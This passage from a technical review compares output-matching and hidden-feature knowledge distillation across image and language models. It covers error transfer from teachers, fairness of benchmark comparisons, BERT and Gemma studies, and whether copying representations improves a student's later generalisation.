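Mason-Williams and colleagues found that when transfer did occur, it raised agreement more on the teacher's wrong answers than on its right ones. On distorted TinyImageNet, students agreed with about 12 percentage points more of the teacher's errors than the best control did, and the increase for correct answers was far smaller. For the larger Shakespeare model, agreement rose by up to 10 points for errors and just over 2 for correct answers. With smaller students, the increases were 6.3 and 1.9 points, and raising the temperature to 4 reduced them to 2.2 and 0.1.

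Their explanation starts from the gradient. At temperature 1, if $p_k$ and $q_k$ are the teacher's and student's probabilities for a wrong class $k$, the derivative of the combined loss with respect to the student's logit is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_k} = q_k - \alpha\,p_k.$$

Any probability that the teacher gives to a wrong class therefore pushes the student towards that class. Since the student already learns the right answers from the labels, the teacher's influence is most visible where its outputs differ from the labels.

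Part of the asymmetry may come from how Mason-Williams and colleagues measure it. An independent student already agrees with most of the teacher's correct answers, so agreement on them has little room to rise. Suppose the teacher is right on 80 of 100 inputs, and an equally accurate student disagrees with it on 8 of those and on 12 of the other 20. If distillation halved the disagreements everywhere, agreement would rise by 5 percentage points on the correct answers and by 30 on the errors. They would call this negative asymmetric transfer, although nothing in the process favours errors. The student would still make more of the teacher's mistakes, and its accuracy might not reveal this.

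A Shakespeare model trained to match hidden features (the output of its teacher's fourth or fifth block) also copied errors disproportionately. The student that matched the fifth block disagreed with its teacher less (20.4%, compared with 24.1% for the fourth) and copied more of its errors. The figures for the independently trained control in this experiment are identical to those for a smaller student in another experiment, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

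In a final experiment, they trained a teacher on text in which every "the" had become "tha", a sequence that never occurred in the original. On clean prompts, the teacher wrote "tha" 454 times and "the" 285 times. A student that gave the teacher 90% of the weight wrote "tha" 436 times on average and "the" 344 times. Students trained without a teacher wrote "tha" 106 times, and those given an equally weighted uniform target wrote it 127 times. Smoothing can't account for this difference, so the student must have learned the misspelling from its teacher.

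## Which signal gives the better student in controlled comparisons

Each of these views has support from experiments in which its own method won. The people who proposed the winning method ran most of these experiments, and choices unrelated to the teaching signal can determine the result.

### What a fair comparison needs

Guigon, Dixon and Sander (2026) ask in *A Study on Hidden Layer Distillation for Large Language Model Pre-Training* whether a practitioner would gain more from a new method or from trying a few more learning rates with ordinary distillation. Answering this requires giving each method the same computation, equally careful tuning and the same starting weights.

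Researchers usually give every method the same number of passes over the data, but each pass takes longer with some methods. When Giakoumoglou and Stathaki timed several methods on one pair of image networks, a training batch took 8 milliseconds with soft targets, 19 with contrastive distillation and 20 with the overhauled feature loss. A student could make more than twice as many passes with soft targets as with contrastive distillation in the same time.

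Tuning is harder to equalise, because researchers have much more reason to tune their own method than its rivals. Often they don't rerun the rivals at all. Giakoumoglou and Stathaki compare their CIFAR-100 students, averaged over five runs, with baseline figures copied from an earlier paper. *Wasserstein Contrastive Representation Distillation* (2020) contains many of the same baseline figures.

Starting weights matter because some students begin as copies of a few of the teacher's layers, so they already have a good deal from the teacher before distillation starts. Random seeds also matter. *Representational Difference Distillation* (2026) notes that results on CIFAR-100 typically differ by a few tenths of a percentage point between runs that differ only in their seed.

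### The CIFAR-100 benchmark

The copied baselines come from Tian and colleagues, who compared their contrastive method with about a dozen others. They used 13 pairs of networks on CIFAR-100, which has 50,000 training images. Researchers were still using their code and one of the pairs in October 2026.

Four other methods rarely beat plain output matching, which combines Hinton's soft targets with labels. Across 13 teacher-student pairs, FitNets-style hints and attention maps each beat it on one, matching similarities beat it on two, and matching distances and angles beat it on none. Three of those four wins were by less than 0.2 points, so they could easily be due to chance.

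Contrastive distillation was an exception. It beat plain output matching on all 13 pairs, by between 0.4 and 2.4 points, and such a consistent lead is unlikely to be due to chance. The overhauled feature loss beat output matching on 10 of the 11 pairs for which Giakoumoglou and Stathaki give a figure. Adding soft targets to the contrastive loss improved the student on 12 of the 13 pairs, though often only slightly. Most representational signals, however, did not beat output matching on this benchmark.

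### Output matching with more data

Hao, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *VanillaKD*, argue that small datasets make plain output matching look worse than it is, a problem they call the "small data pitfall". They compared plain matching with two refined output losses, decoupled distillation and DIST, which relaxes the requirement to match probabilities exactly. In the ImageNet results published with those methods, plain matching trailed the better of the two by 1.41 points for one pair of networks and 4.66 points for another. When Hao and colleagues trained all the students for 300 passes instead of 90, with a different optimiser, the gaps fell to 0.06 and 0.03 points.

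The same approach failed on CIFAR-100, where plain matching still trailed by 2.17 and 2.25 points after ten times as many passes with more heavily altered images. The student therefore needed more images as well as longer training.

Even on CIFAR-100, the training recipe mattered as much as the signal. For the pair in the table below, the stronger recipe raised the student's accuracy with plain output matching from 73.33% to 75.90%, above the 75.51% that contrastive distillation reached with the original recipe.

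Hao and colleagues tested feature and relational methods on ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training images, using a ResNet-152 teacher and a ResNet-50 student. The table shows their results alongside those from the CIFAR-100 benchmark. Correlation congruence is another relational method, and ReviewKD is a feature method that aligns layers in a more elaborate way.

| Training signal | CIFAR-100, one pair | Wins over soft targets in 13 pairs | ImageNet, 300 passes | ImageNet, 600 passes | GPU hours for 300 passes |
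|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 72.50% | – | 79.80% | 80.38% | – |
| Soft targets | 73.33% | – | 80.55% | 81.33% | 264 |
| FitNets-style hints | 73.50% | 1 | – | – | – |
| Attention maps | 73.44% | 1 | – | – | – |
| Similarities | 72.94% | 2 | – | – | – |
| Correlation congruence | 72.97% | 0 | 79.55% | 80.33% | 265 |
| Distances and angles | 71.90% | 0 | 79.53% | 80.38% | 282 |
| Contrastive | 75.51% | 13 | 79.33% | 80.18% | 307 |
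| ReviewKD | – | – | 80.06% | 80.76% | 439 |

Contrastive distillation had the best score on CIFAR-100 and the worst on ImageNet. Three of the four feature and relational methods produced students that did no better on ImageNet than one trained without a teacher. ReviewKD improved the student, but less than soft targets did, and it took two thirds more computing time.

In the ImageNet comparison, Hao and colleagues report trying many learning rates and other settings for the output methods, but not for the feature and relational ones. They also trained the feature and relational students without soft targets, although practitioners often combine the two. These signals were poor replacements for outputs on ImageNet, but the comparison did not test whether adding them to outputs would help.

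The ranking also doesn't carry over to object detection. Giakoumoglou and Stathaki list results for a ResNet-18 detector, which reached 33.3 on the standard detection score without a teacher. With a ResNet-101 teacher, it reached 34.0 using soft targets and 36.8 using ReviewKD. As in the earlier detection experiments, features helped more than class probabilities. Output matching can still help indirectly. Hao and colleagues built a detector on a ResNet-50 that they had distilled on ImageNet with soft targets. It scored 41.8, compared with 38.7 for one built on the best ResNet-50 trained without a teacher.

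### BERT students and their starting weights

The papers on TinyBERT and MiniLM, two methods for distilling BERT, each reported that its own method was better. Wang, Weissweiler and colleagues (2023), in *How to Distill your BERT*, therefore tested the main losses in a single framework. In one experiment, the teacher was a twelve-layer RoBERTa, a variant of BERT. They copied three of the teacher's layers into each three-layer student before training, and varied which three they copied. The table gives average scores on seven language tasks, over four runs.

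| Training signal | Started from layers 4, 8 and 12 | Layers 1, 8 and 12 | Layers 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft targets | 71.8 | 76.2 | 79.4 |
| Hidden features of the first token | 73.2 | 76.7 | 78.5 |
| Hidden features of all tokens | 75.8 | 77.6 | 78.8 |
| Attention, squared error | 76.5 | 77.2 | 77.6 |
| Attention, KL divergence | 77.0 | 77.2 | 77.7 |

Attention beat soft targets by up to 5.2 points when students started from every fourth layer. With the first three layers instead, soft targets did better and gave the best score in the table. Changing the starting layers moved the soft-target students' scores by 7.6 points, more than changing the signal did in any column. Which signal did better therefore depended on the starting layers, so a paper that tested only one set could have favoured either signal.

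Students that learned from internal signals copied them from the same layers they had started with, so those that started with the first three layers received no features or attention from higher layers. This may be why they gained less from the better starting point. All the students that learned from internal signals also trained on those signals for ten passes before training on the outputs for ten more. The soft-target students skipped the first stage, so their best result came from less training.

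The evidence for attention is stronger in the second experiment, in which six-layer students learned from BERT on general text before fine-tuning on the tasks. Students with random starting weights averaged 79.3 with soft targets, 79.7 with the hidden features of all tokens and 81.3 with attention matched by squared error. Students that started from the teacher's first six layers scored 79.6, 79.9 and 80.8, so attention led with or without inherited weights. Its lead depended on the loss, however, since matching attention by KL divergence averaged only 78.4. The MiniLM paper had found KL divergence better, but its students trained for four times as many steps.

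### The Gemma study

Current language models, unlike BERT, predict one token at a time. Guigon, Dixon and Sander at Google DeepMind ran the most careful comparison of hidden-feature and output distillation for such models.

They trained the teacher, a version of Gemma 3 with 3.4 billion parameters and 34 layers, on 106 billion tokens of English web text from the C4 dataset. The students had 123 million and 735 million parameters and started from random weights. The smaller one trained on up to 108 billion tokens and the larger on up to 168 billion, which is 54 and 12 times the amount that would be most efficient if only training computation mattered. Developers often train small models for this long because it improves them without increasing the computation needed to run them.

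They tested two ways of using hidden features. "Hints first" follows the two stages of *FitNets*. It uses the first 1% to 5% of the computation to train on hints from the teacher's middle layer and the rest for ordinary distillation. The joint method trains on the features and the outputs together throughout. Both methods compare only the directions of the feature vectors, because the residual stream of these models grows in magnitude from layer to layer, and a student with fewer layers can't reach the teacher's scale.

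All the methods received the same amount of computation, which isn't the same as the same number of tokens. If a student has $N$ parameters in its layers, a width of $d$ and a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, ordinary training costs about

$$6N + 6dV$$

operations per token, where the second term pays for the logits. For the smaller student, $N$ is about 100 million, $d$ is 640 and $V$ is 32,000, so the two terms are about 600 million and 123 million. Training on hints involves only the lower half of the network and no logits, so it costs about $3N$ plus a little for the projector, or 44% as much. The joint method costs 2.7% more than ordinary training. These figures leave out the teacher, because Guigon and colleagues had stored its outputs and features in advance.

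They also tried the same twelve combinations of learning rate, temperature and teacher weight for output distillation as for the competing methods. The table shows the best students of each kind. Log-perplexity is the average loss per token on new C4 text, and the error rate is an average over five tests of common sense, science and word prediction.

| Training method | Log-perplexity, 123M | Log-perplexity, 735M | Error rate, 123M | Error rate, 735M |
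|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only, no teacher | 3.063 | 2.639 | 49.6% | 39.7% |
| Teacher's outputs | 3.005 | 2.609 | 47.9% | 38.3% |
| Outputs and features jointly | 3.005 | 2.608 | 47.7% | 38.5% |
| Hints first, then outputs | 3.000 | 2.607 | 48.2% | 38.6% |
| Teacher (for comparison) | 2.397 | 2.397 | 32.5% | 32.5% |

The joint method made practically no difference. Hints gave a small but consistent improvement in log-perplexity. Students trained with hints did better in 44 of 48 comparisons at identical settings, equally well in three and worse in one. At the best settings, the improvement was only 0.005 for the smaller student (reducing its perplexity from 20.19 to 20.09) and 0.002 for the larger, less than a tenth of what the teacher's outputs had contributed. On the five tests, neither method was consistently better than outputs alone.

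The improvement from hints was largest where output distillation was badly tuned, reaching 0.023 for the larger student at the lowest learning rate. Guigon and colleagues suggest that hints give the student a better starting point for learning the outputs without changing what it can eventually learn. This agrees with the *FitNets* experiments, in which hints mattered most for networks that were otherwise hard to train.

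They give several reasons why earlier papers found larger gains. Most of those papers matched the number of tokens rather than the computation. Most also distilled encoders such as BERT, often for a single task, after pretraining had already shaped the features and given the student a clearer target. And they rarely tuned output distillation as carefully as the new method. The Gemma results show how much this tuning can matter. At the best learning rate and teacher weight, setting the temperature to 0.5 instead of 1 raised the smaller student's log-perplexity from 3.005 to 3.031. Comparing hints at their best with outputs at that temperature would have given a gain six times too large.

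Guigon and colleagues also acknowledge that a method designed for small convolutional networks may need a different loss or projector to work in large transformers. They used features from only one teacher layer and couldn't repeat runs with different seeds, so the consistency of the improvement is better evidence than any single result. Output distillation was also at a disadvantage because they stored only the teacher's 128 most probable tokens at each position.

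### Students that inherit the teacher's layers

Other recent experiments on language models have found a benefit from hidden features. In *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference*, Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) present a system for recording a model's internal activations and demonstrate it with distillation. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers, on half of HellaSwag, a test in which the model picks the most plausible of four continuations. Then they made students by copying 9, 18 or 24 of its layers and trained them on the same half.

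| Student's training | 9 layers | 18 layers | 24 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None after removing layers | 26.0% | 26.5% | 41.8% |
| Labels only | 29.5% | 43.0% | 57.2% |
| Teacher's outputs | 33.8% | 52.2% | 62.8% |
| Teacher's outputs and hidden features | 36.2% | 55.1% | 64.8% |

The teacher scored 77.0%. Hidden features added between 2 and 3 points at every size, whereas they added nothing reliable to the Gemma students.

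The most obvious difference is that these students inherited their layers. The 18-layer student kept half of the teacher's layers intact, yet before retraining it scored barely more than the 25% expected from guessing. Each copied layer had learned to work on the output of the layer below it in the teacher, and that layer was often missing. A loss on hidden features trains the student to produce the input each remaining layer should receive. This can help repair the gaps, which a student that starts from random weights doesn't have. The student also has the teacher's width and starts with its coordinate frame, so the loss needs no projector and doesn't penalise an arbitrary rotation.

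Inheritance also helps explain why training on features alone can work in one case and fail in another. Kovalev and Tikhomirov (2025), in *Iterative Layer-wise Distillation for Efficient Compression of Large Language Models*, removed two layers from Qwen2.5-3B, which lowered its average score on seven tasks from 0.636 to 0.608. Training on hidden features alone raised it to between 0.623 and 0.625. The student still had the teacher's output layer, so features close to the teacher's led to similar predictions. In *The Gradient That Top-k Distillation Never Computes* (2026), by contrast, feature matching without an output loss gave a perplexity of 83,248 with Qwen3-1.7B as the teacher, while training on outputs gave about 18. The perplexity was this high even though the feature loss fell during training.

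Kovalev and Tikhomirov's results are also a reason to be careful with the gain of 2 to 3 points on HellaSwag. Their output distillation scored between 0.608 and 0.624, depending on how they set up the KL divergence, and the lowest score was no better than that of the pruned model without retraining. The best combination of outputs and features scored 0.626, so the features seem to add 1.8 points over the weakest output baseline but only 0.2 over the strongest. Yu and colleagues report one output baseline per student on a single test, and don't describe how they tuned it.

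Inherited layers can't explain every positive result. In *Improving Language Model Distillation Through Hidden State Matching*, Dasgupta and Cohn (2025) build their students from scratch and match hidden features with a CKA loss instead of a projector. They describe the method as competitive with the best existing ones at similar compression rates. Their models were BERT and three encoder–decoders, BART, mBART and T5, which read a whole text before they write, so the difference in architecture that Guigon and colleagues mention could account for the disagreement. The Gemma students also used a projector, which could be another reason. According to *Task-Based Flexible Feature Distillation for LLMs* (2025), Dasgupta and Cohn showed that projectors can make students worse at generating text.

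The amount of training data may matter as much as inheritance. In the reverse-layer experiment with BERT, matching features helped randomly initialised students more than those with inherited weights, which contradicts the inheritance explanation. But those students, like the pruned Qwen3 students, were trained on data for one task. When BERT students were trained on general text, adding hidden features to soft targets raised the score by only 0.4 points for students starting from random weights and 0.3 for those starting from inherited ones. The Gemma students, trained on over 100 billion tokens, gained almost nothing. In image classification, feature and relational losses also do best on small datasets. A student with little data may need the teacher's features to learn what it could otherwise learn from more examples.

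These language-model experiments all train the student on text it did not generate. *OPRD* (2026) proposes adding hidden-state supervision to on-policy distillation, where the teacher already computes its features when it grades the student's own text.

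## Whether copying representations copies abilities

Almost all the comparisons so far tested students immediately after distillation. A student may also differ from its teacher in how well it learns something new afterwards, which helps explain why two experiments from 2026 reached opposite conclusions about hidden features. Han argues that a student acquires its teacher's abilities from the teacher's outputs, not its features. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, found that copying features, but not outputs, improved how well a student generalised after later training.

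### Rebuilding a damaged language model

In the main experiments, Han damages a language model and then tries to repair it with signals from the intact original. The teacher is Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has 24 layers. The student starts as a copy of the teacher with the weights of some or all layers replaced by random ones. The embedding matrix, which turns tokens into vectors, stays intact. In this model the same matrix also turns the last layer's features into logits, so the student keeps the teacher's output layer.

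Han repairs the student with a CKA loss on the features of every layer, with the KL divergence between the two models' output probabilities, or with both. These are the results when all 24 layers start from random weights:

| Training signal | CKA with the teacher | Perplexity relative to the teacher's | Next-token agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features | 0.999 | About 3 million times | About 0% |
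| Outputs | 0.894 | 1.02 times | 99% |
| Both | 0.992 | 1.07 times | 92% |

The student whose geometry almost perfectly matched the teacher's couldn't predict text at all, while the student trained on outputs did nearly as well as the teacher. The output-trained student's CKA was also close to the 0.90 that Han's partly damaged models scored before any repair, so CKA in this range doesn't distinguish working models from broken ones.

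Han's explanation is the rotation argument: the CKA loss allows rotated features that the output matrix can't use.

The feature losses may also have failed partly because they compare only the last token of each text, whereas the output loss covers every token. When Han restricted the output loss to the last token, it also failed. The KL divergence at that token fell to 0.03, but perplexity remained more than 700 times the teacher's. The CKA loss gave a similar result on a model with 40% of its middle layers damaged, with perplexity 742 times the teacher's. Some of the apparent difference between features and outputs may therefore come from supervising one token rather than all of them.

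A CKA of 0.999 can also hide missing information. Suppose a teacher's features vary in two independent directions, and the second has a twentieth of the variance of the first. A student that lost the second direction entirely would have a CKA of

$$\frac{20 \times 20}{20\,\sqrt{20^2 + 1^2}} \approx 0.999.$$

If the second direction distinguished "engine" from "anchor", the student's predictions would be much worse. Han rejects this explanation because a loss based on normalised Gram matrices ignores rotations, just as CKA does. But the two losses are equivalent, so they would miss the same small directions.

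Another of Han's experiments suggests that small errors do matter. Han altered blocks of layers in Qwen2.5-0.5B to varying degrees and transplanted them into intact copies of the model, 135 times in total. A transplant counted as successful if the model's perplexity less than doubled. Transplants with higher CKA at the join succeeded more often, but those near the output failed even with a CKA of about 1.00. Han attributes these failures to late layers turning small mismatches into large changes in the output.

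### The output layer and the training text

Larger models usually have a separate output matrix. Han damaged two such models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and repaired them mainly with output matching. When Han froze Qwen's output matrix, perplexity on the kind of text used in training fell to 2.3 times the teacher's. Training the output matrix along with the damaged layers reduced the ratio to 1.2. For Llama, the ratio was 1.00 with a trained output matrix.

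Han concludes that the output layer has to adapt to the repaired features. The same reasoning suggests testing the students trained on features alone by freezing their hidden layers and training a new output layer, but Han's experiments don't include this test. If rotation is the only problem, a single matrix can undo it. Han shows this for a tiny two-layer network, where a calculated rotation recovers the original features to within rounding error. However, Han created that mismatch by rotating the features directly, and features that a student learns through a CKA loss may also lack some of the teacher's information.

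Output matching repaired the models only for the kinds of text it covered. When Han rebuilt all the layers of the smallest model using text from one domain, its perplexity on another domain was about 10,000 times the teacher's. Adding text from the second domain brought that down to about 1.0 times. The same thing happened with the larger models:

| Model, with output layer trained | Other domain absent from training | Other domain included |
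|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 211 times | 1.4 times |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 159 times | 1.10 times |

These figures are perplexities on the other domain relative to the teacher's. With the output layer frozen, Qwen's figure was 88 times, so training that layer on too narrow a corpus made the model worse elsewhere. In practice, a student copies the teacher's function only on inputs like those in its training text.

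### A wider teacher

All these students had the same architecture as their teachers and shared at least their embeddings. Han also ran two experiments with a larger teacher, Qwen2.5-1.5B, whose layers are 1,536 numbers wide, compared with 896 in the student. In the first, the student again had damaged middle layers, and output matching alone brought next-token agreement to about 98%. Adding a projector and a feature loss roughly doubled the training time without improving the student, and made training unstable when the feature loss had more weight.

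The student did much less well when it wrote freely than on tests of next-token agreement, where it is given the preceding text and predicts one token at a time. It wrote grammatical prose on the right topic, but it drifted away from what the teacher would have written, tended to repeat itself and made up details. Small errors add up over a long passage. If a student agrees with its teacher on 98% of tokens and its errors are independent, it has only a 36% chance of reproducing 50 tokens in a row.

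Accumulated errors can't be the whole explanation, because the KL divergence still averaged about 1.25 when Han tested the student on text written by the teacher. This means that, as a geometric average, the student gave the teacher's likely tokens about 3.5 times less probability than the teacher did. The student had trained on Wikipedia text, which may have been too different from the teacher's own writing. Han didn't try on-policy distillation, which addresses a related problem.

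The second experiment used an undamaged student, as ordinary distillation does. The student's perplexity on new Wikipedia text was 21.15 at the start, 20.77 after output matching, and 20.94 after training on outputs and features together. Training on features alone raised it above a million in all three runs. This feature loss averaged over tokens, so the last-token problem doesn't explain the collapse. But Han points out that the output matrix received no gradient from the feature loss, so it couldn't adjust as the features changed.

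In another test with tiny transformers, Han recalculated the best possible projector at every step. Students trained on features still agreed with the teacher on only 3% of tokens, compared with 21% for students trained to match outputs. Han takes this as evidence that the failure is structural. The test rules out a badly trained projector as the cause, but the feature loss didn't train the output layer to use the features.

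Han reports that adding the ordinary next-token loss made perplexity about ten times worse, even at lower learning rates. This calls for some caution about the set-up, because training on that loss should normally improve perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss on new text.

### Models with the same loss and different prospects

Yang and Park trained 278 small transformers that differed only in their random seeds, which set the starting weights and the order of the data. The training text consisted of geometric facts about 5,175 cities, such as "dist(p_6400, p_8995)=728", which gives the distance between two numbered cities. The text never included the cities' coordinates, so a model had to infer a map from the facts.

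Yang and Park then fine-tuned every model on a new task, calculating the angle between a line joining two cities and a line joining two others. In each training example, all four cities were in the Americas or all four were outside them. The generalisation test mixed cities from both groups, and answers within 10 degrees counted as correct. Guessing scores 0.06, and Yang and Park count only scores above 0.205 as generalisation.

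The models' final pretraining losses were within 5% of one another, yet their scores ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Of the 278 models, 62 generalised at all and 15 reached 0.30. Only two of those 15 were among the 27 models with the lowest pretraining loss. Most models had learned the task itself, since the median accuracy on new examples of the trained kind was 0.89. In a random sample of 43 models, each fine-tuned ten times, the pretraining seed accounted for 74% of the variation in generalisation. A good result seemed to depend on a particular combination of starting weights and data order. When Yang and Park recombined the starting weights and data orders of ten models, a model's original score didn't predict how well either would do in a new combination.

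The researchers suspected that the difference came from the maps the models had formed, and tested this by supplying the correct map. A learned linear projection converted each city's true coordinates into a vector, which they added to the city's hidden features at every layer after the first, during both pretraining and fine-tuning. Generalisation rose from 0.17 to 0.90, but it stayed at 0.17 when they shuffled the coordinates so that every city had a consistent but wrong position.

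Correct geometry is therefore enough for good generalisation in this setting. However, the models received the coordinates from outside instead of learning them, so this isn't distillation. Without the coordinates at test time, performance fell to chance or below.

### Transferring a map between models

To transfer a map from one model to another, Yang and Park used a squared-error loss on the fifth of the six layers:

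$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{map}} = \lVert h_5^S(x) - h_5^T(x)\rVert^2.$$

The student was first trained with this loss on ordinary pretraining text, which didn't include the angle task, and then fine-tuned on the task with the loss still active. For comparison, other students were trained to match the same teacher's output probabilities, using the same text, number of steps and fine-tuning procedure.

| Student's training | Poor seed 1 | Poor seed 2 | Groups kept apart |
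|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 0.096 | 0.075 | 0.080 |
| Teacher's outputs | 0.073 | 0.073 | 0.078 |
| Teacher's outputs, five times the weight | 0.110 | 0.104 | – |
| Teacher's features | 0.280 | 0.271 | 0.320 |

Output matching brought the students' behaviour closer to the teacher's. For the two poor seeds, the KL divergence fell from 0.060 to 0.026 and from 0.095 to 0.021, and next-token agreement rose from 81% to 83% and 84%. But neither student generalised better. Yang and Park relate this to subliminal learning, in which a teacher's outputs pass on its traits only to students that share its base model.

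The loss compares the raw coordinates of two models that started from different random weights, without a projector. Han's rotation argument counts against such a loss, but the loss worked here because the student could still learn the teacher's particular arrangement of coordinates, and fine-tuning could adapt the last layer and the output layer to it.

When Yang and Park had students copy the map and then switched off the feature loss before fine-tuning, one student reached 0.20 and then fell to 0.13, and the other scored 0.10. The students did best when the teacher's features remained a target throughout fine-tuning, but even then they scored far below the 0.90 that models achieved with the true coordinates.

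The "groups kept apart" column shows a harder case. Yang and Park pretrained some models on text in which no statement related a city in the Americas to a city elsewhere. These models formed two separate maps, and none of 30 fine-tuning runs generalised across them. Adding, after pretraining, statements that connected the groups didn't help in any of 25 runs. Copying features from a teacher trained on both groups together raised the score from 0.080 to 0.320.

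A student trained on the teacher's features can learn where the Americas lie relative to Europe from texts that never mention both, because those features place cities from both regions on a single world map. The teacher's outputs contain this information only when the questions connect the two regions, so its answer to a statement about two American cities doesn't provide it.

### Which teachers help

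Yang and Park also copied features from 274 of their models, one at a time, into the same poor student. Every teacher improved the student's score, but some helped much more than others, with a maximum of 0.32. To explain the differences, they used another version of fine-tuning that limits how quickly a model's layer-5 features can change. The teacher's score under this restriction correlated strongly with the student's improvement (0.70). In an experiment with 29 teachers, the correlation with the teacher's score after ordinary fine-tuning was −0.21.

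A model can thus be a useful teacher even if it does not generalise well after ordinary fine-tuning. Yang and Park explain that ordinary fine-tuning often reshapes a model's features to fit the training examples, which can damage a good map. When they restricted this reshaping, models with poor maps failed to learn even the kind of example they were training on, and accuracy on new examples of that kind ranged from 0.10 to 0.86. On this account, a representation is good if the model can learn the task without changing it much.

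The experiments did not show what makes a map good. Simple summaries of the geometry hardly correlated with generalisation. How accurately a linear probe could read the correct angle from a model before fine-tuning was a better predictor, but only seven of the 15 best models were in the top tenth by this measure.

### The Pythia replication

The distillation result also holds in Pythia, a family of language models that includes ten versions of the same model trained from different seeds. Yang and Park taught these models facts about invented people, cities and countries. The fine-tuning text gave the city each of 400 people lived in and the country each city was in, but for only 240 of the people did it include questions about which country they lived in. The test covered these questions for the other 160, so the models had to combine two facts they had learned separately.

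The weakest version of Pythia-160M scored 0.222 after ordinary fine-tuning. Keeping its tenth-layer features close to their original values raised the score to 0.256, and copying a stronger version's features at that layer raised it to 0.403. At layer 2, copying features did no better than the corresponding control, which kept the model's own features close to their original values.

Yang and Park tried two teachers, two students and several weights for the feature loss in Pythia-410M. At layers 20 and 22 of 24, one student's score rose from 0.278 to between 0.47 and 0.56, and the other's rose from 0.370 to between 0.48 and 0.55. At layer 16, the same weights added little beyond the control. An earlier trial at layers 8 and 12 also failed, but it used larger weights, so depth may not have been the only cause. One of the two teachers had scored only 0.30 after ordinary fine-tuning, the same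 as the weakest seed, so again the useful teachers weren't simply those that learned the task best.

Output matching raised next-token agreement to 92–96%, but the scores stayed close to those after ordinary fine-tuning. Each score is the best from repeated tests during training, so all conditions probably score somewhat too high.

### Fractured representations

The fractured entangled representation hypothesis of Kumar and colleagues describes two problems in a network's representations that its behaviour may not reveal. A representation is fractured if the network stores one regularity as several separate copies, such as one mechanism for the left half of a face and another for the right. It is entangled if features that should be independent affect each other. Kumar and colleagues suggest that ordinary gradient descent tends to produce both problems, and that they can make a network worse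 at generalising and learning even when its present outputs are perfect.

Kumar and colleagues' skull networks, described in the first section, are an extreme case of output distillation. The network trained by gradient descent used a layered version of the evolved network's architecture and learned from the evolved network's output at every pixel. When Kumar and colleagues changed single weights in the evolved network, the mouth opened or an eye winked while the rest of the skull stayed largely coherent. In the trained network, changing a single weight distorted the whole picture.

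Evidence that language models have the same problem is much weaker. Kumar and colleagues cite GPT-3, a 2020 model, which correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in three out of three trials but got the same sum wrong every time when the objects were chickens, ducks and geese. They take this as a sign that GPT-3 had several separate mechanisms for addition. More capable models make fewer such mistakes, but that doesn't show whether their representations are less fractured.

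Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested whether these internal differences affect later learning. They repeatedly fine-tuned networks to change one part of a picture and then change it back, for example by opening the skull's mouth and then restoring the original. After 30 rounds, the error in the rest of the picture was 2.9 to 12 times lower in the evolved networks than in networks trained to draw the same pictures. The evolved networks lost this advantage when the change didn't suit their organisation, for example when they had to draw an X on one side of the skull.

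The main tests somewhat favoured the evolved networks, because most of the target pictures came from changing one of their own weights. Lehman and Stanley therefore had an image-editing model produce new versions with an open mouth or a smaller nose. The evolved networks still forgot less in the long run, although when measured by pixel error the advantage appeared only after 26 to 67 rounds.

They then distilled the evolved networks' organisation into ordinary eight-layer networks. For a set $\mathcal{P}$ of pixel pairs that the evolved network represents as similar, the student minimised

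$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pair}} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{P}|}\sum_{(a,b)\in\mathcal{P}} \lVert h(x_a) - h(x_b)\rVert^2,$$

while also learning to draw the picture. This relational loss reduced later forgetting in three of the four tasks. Lehman and Stanley switched it off before fine-tuning, so the benefit must have come from the organisation the student had already acquired. The effect was less clear when they compared pictures with CLIP, a model that judges similarity by content. On that measure, students in two of the four tasks forgot as much as networks trained without the extra loss.

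A network can learn to organise its features usefully without a teacher. Lehman and Stanley reduced forgetting in a butterfly network by 47% by training it to represent mirrored pixels similarly. Imposing the wrong axis of symmetry made forgetting worse. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) trained a second network to compress the main network's hidden features, and added a loss that encouraged the main network to make them easy to compress. Their butterfly networks had more regular internal patterns but produced almost the same picture. On division modulo 97, a small transformer trained this way reached 99% accuracy on unseen problems in about a twelfth as many steps as one that used only weight decay, a standard regulariser. These results partly fit the sceptical view, since a suitable regulariser may provide some of what a student gains from a teacher's features.

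### Why the two results differ

Han and Yang and Park differ on three points that could each affect the result.

| | Han | Yang and Park |
|---|---|---|
| Ability tested | Predicting text immediately after distillation | Generalising after fine-tuning on a new task |
| Training of the output layer when students copy features | None from the feature loss | Fine-tuning on correct answers |
| Data used for output matching | Text similar to the test text in the successful cases | Text on which the teacher gives no useful answers to the new task |

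Han counts only a model's present outputs as capability, so a feature loss can help only if the output layer can use the resulting features. Yang and Park test what a model can learn next, and fine-tuning gives its last layers a chance to adapt. Yang and Park's feature-distilled students also always had another training signal, while Han never fine-tuned the restored models on a new task. Given these differences, the results are compatible. Training on features alone may not produce a working model, and a model that works because it was trained to match the teacher's outputs may still lack the teacher's potential to learn new tasks.

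Yang and Park's comparison with output matching is also limited because the teachers' outputs did not yet show an ability that a student could copy. Before fine-tuning, all the models scored at chance on the angle task, and the Pythia models answered none of the two-fact questions. A student trained on the outputs of an already fine-tuned teacher, including its answers about mixed groups of cities, might well learn the task.

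The outputs on ordinary text contained some information about the map, since the teacher could calculate distances. But in "dist(p_6400, p_8995)=728", only the last three characters depend on where the cities are. The loss covered all the characters, including city numbers that no model could predict. The average KL divergence may therefore be low despite errors in the distances. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* also found image classifiers that confidently predicted the same labels with dissimilar features, so a small difference in outputs does not guarantee that the student acquired the teacher's map.

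A stricter version of Yang and Park's experiment could show whether the output data or the signal itself was responsible. One student would learn to match the teacher's answers to geometric questions about pairs of cities, both within and between the groups, with the loss applied only to the answers. Training would continue until its answers to unseen questions matched the teacher's at least as closely as those of a student trained on features. Both students would then learn the angle task without further signal from the teacher. If they generalised equally well, the original output matching covered too little of the function. If the student trained on features still did better, features would contain something useful for later learning that well-matched outputs don't pass on.

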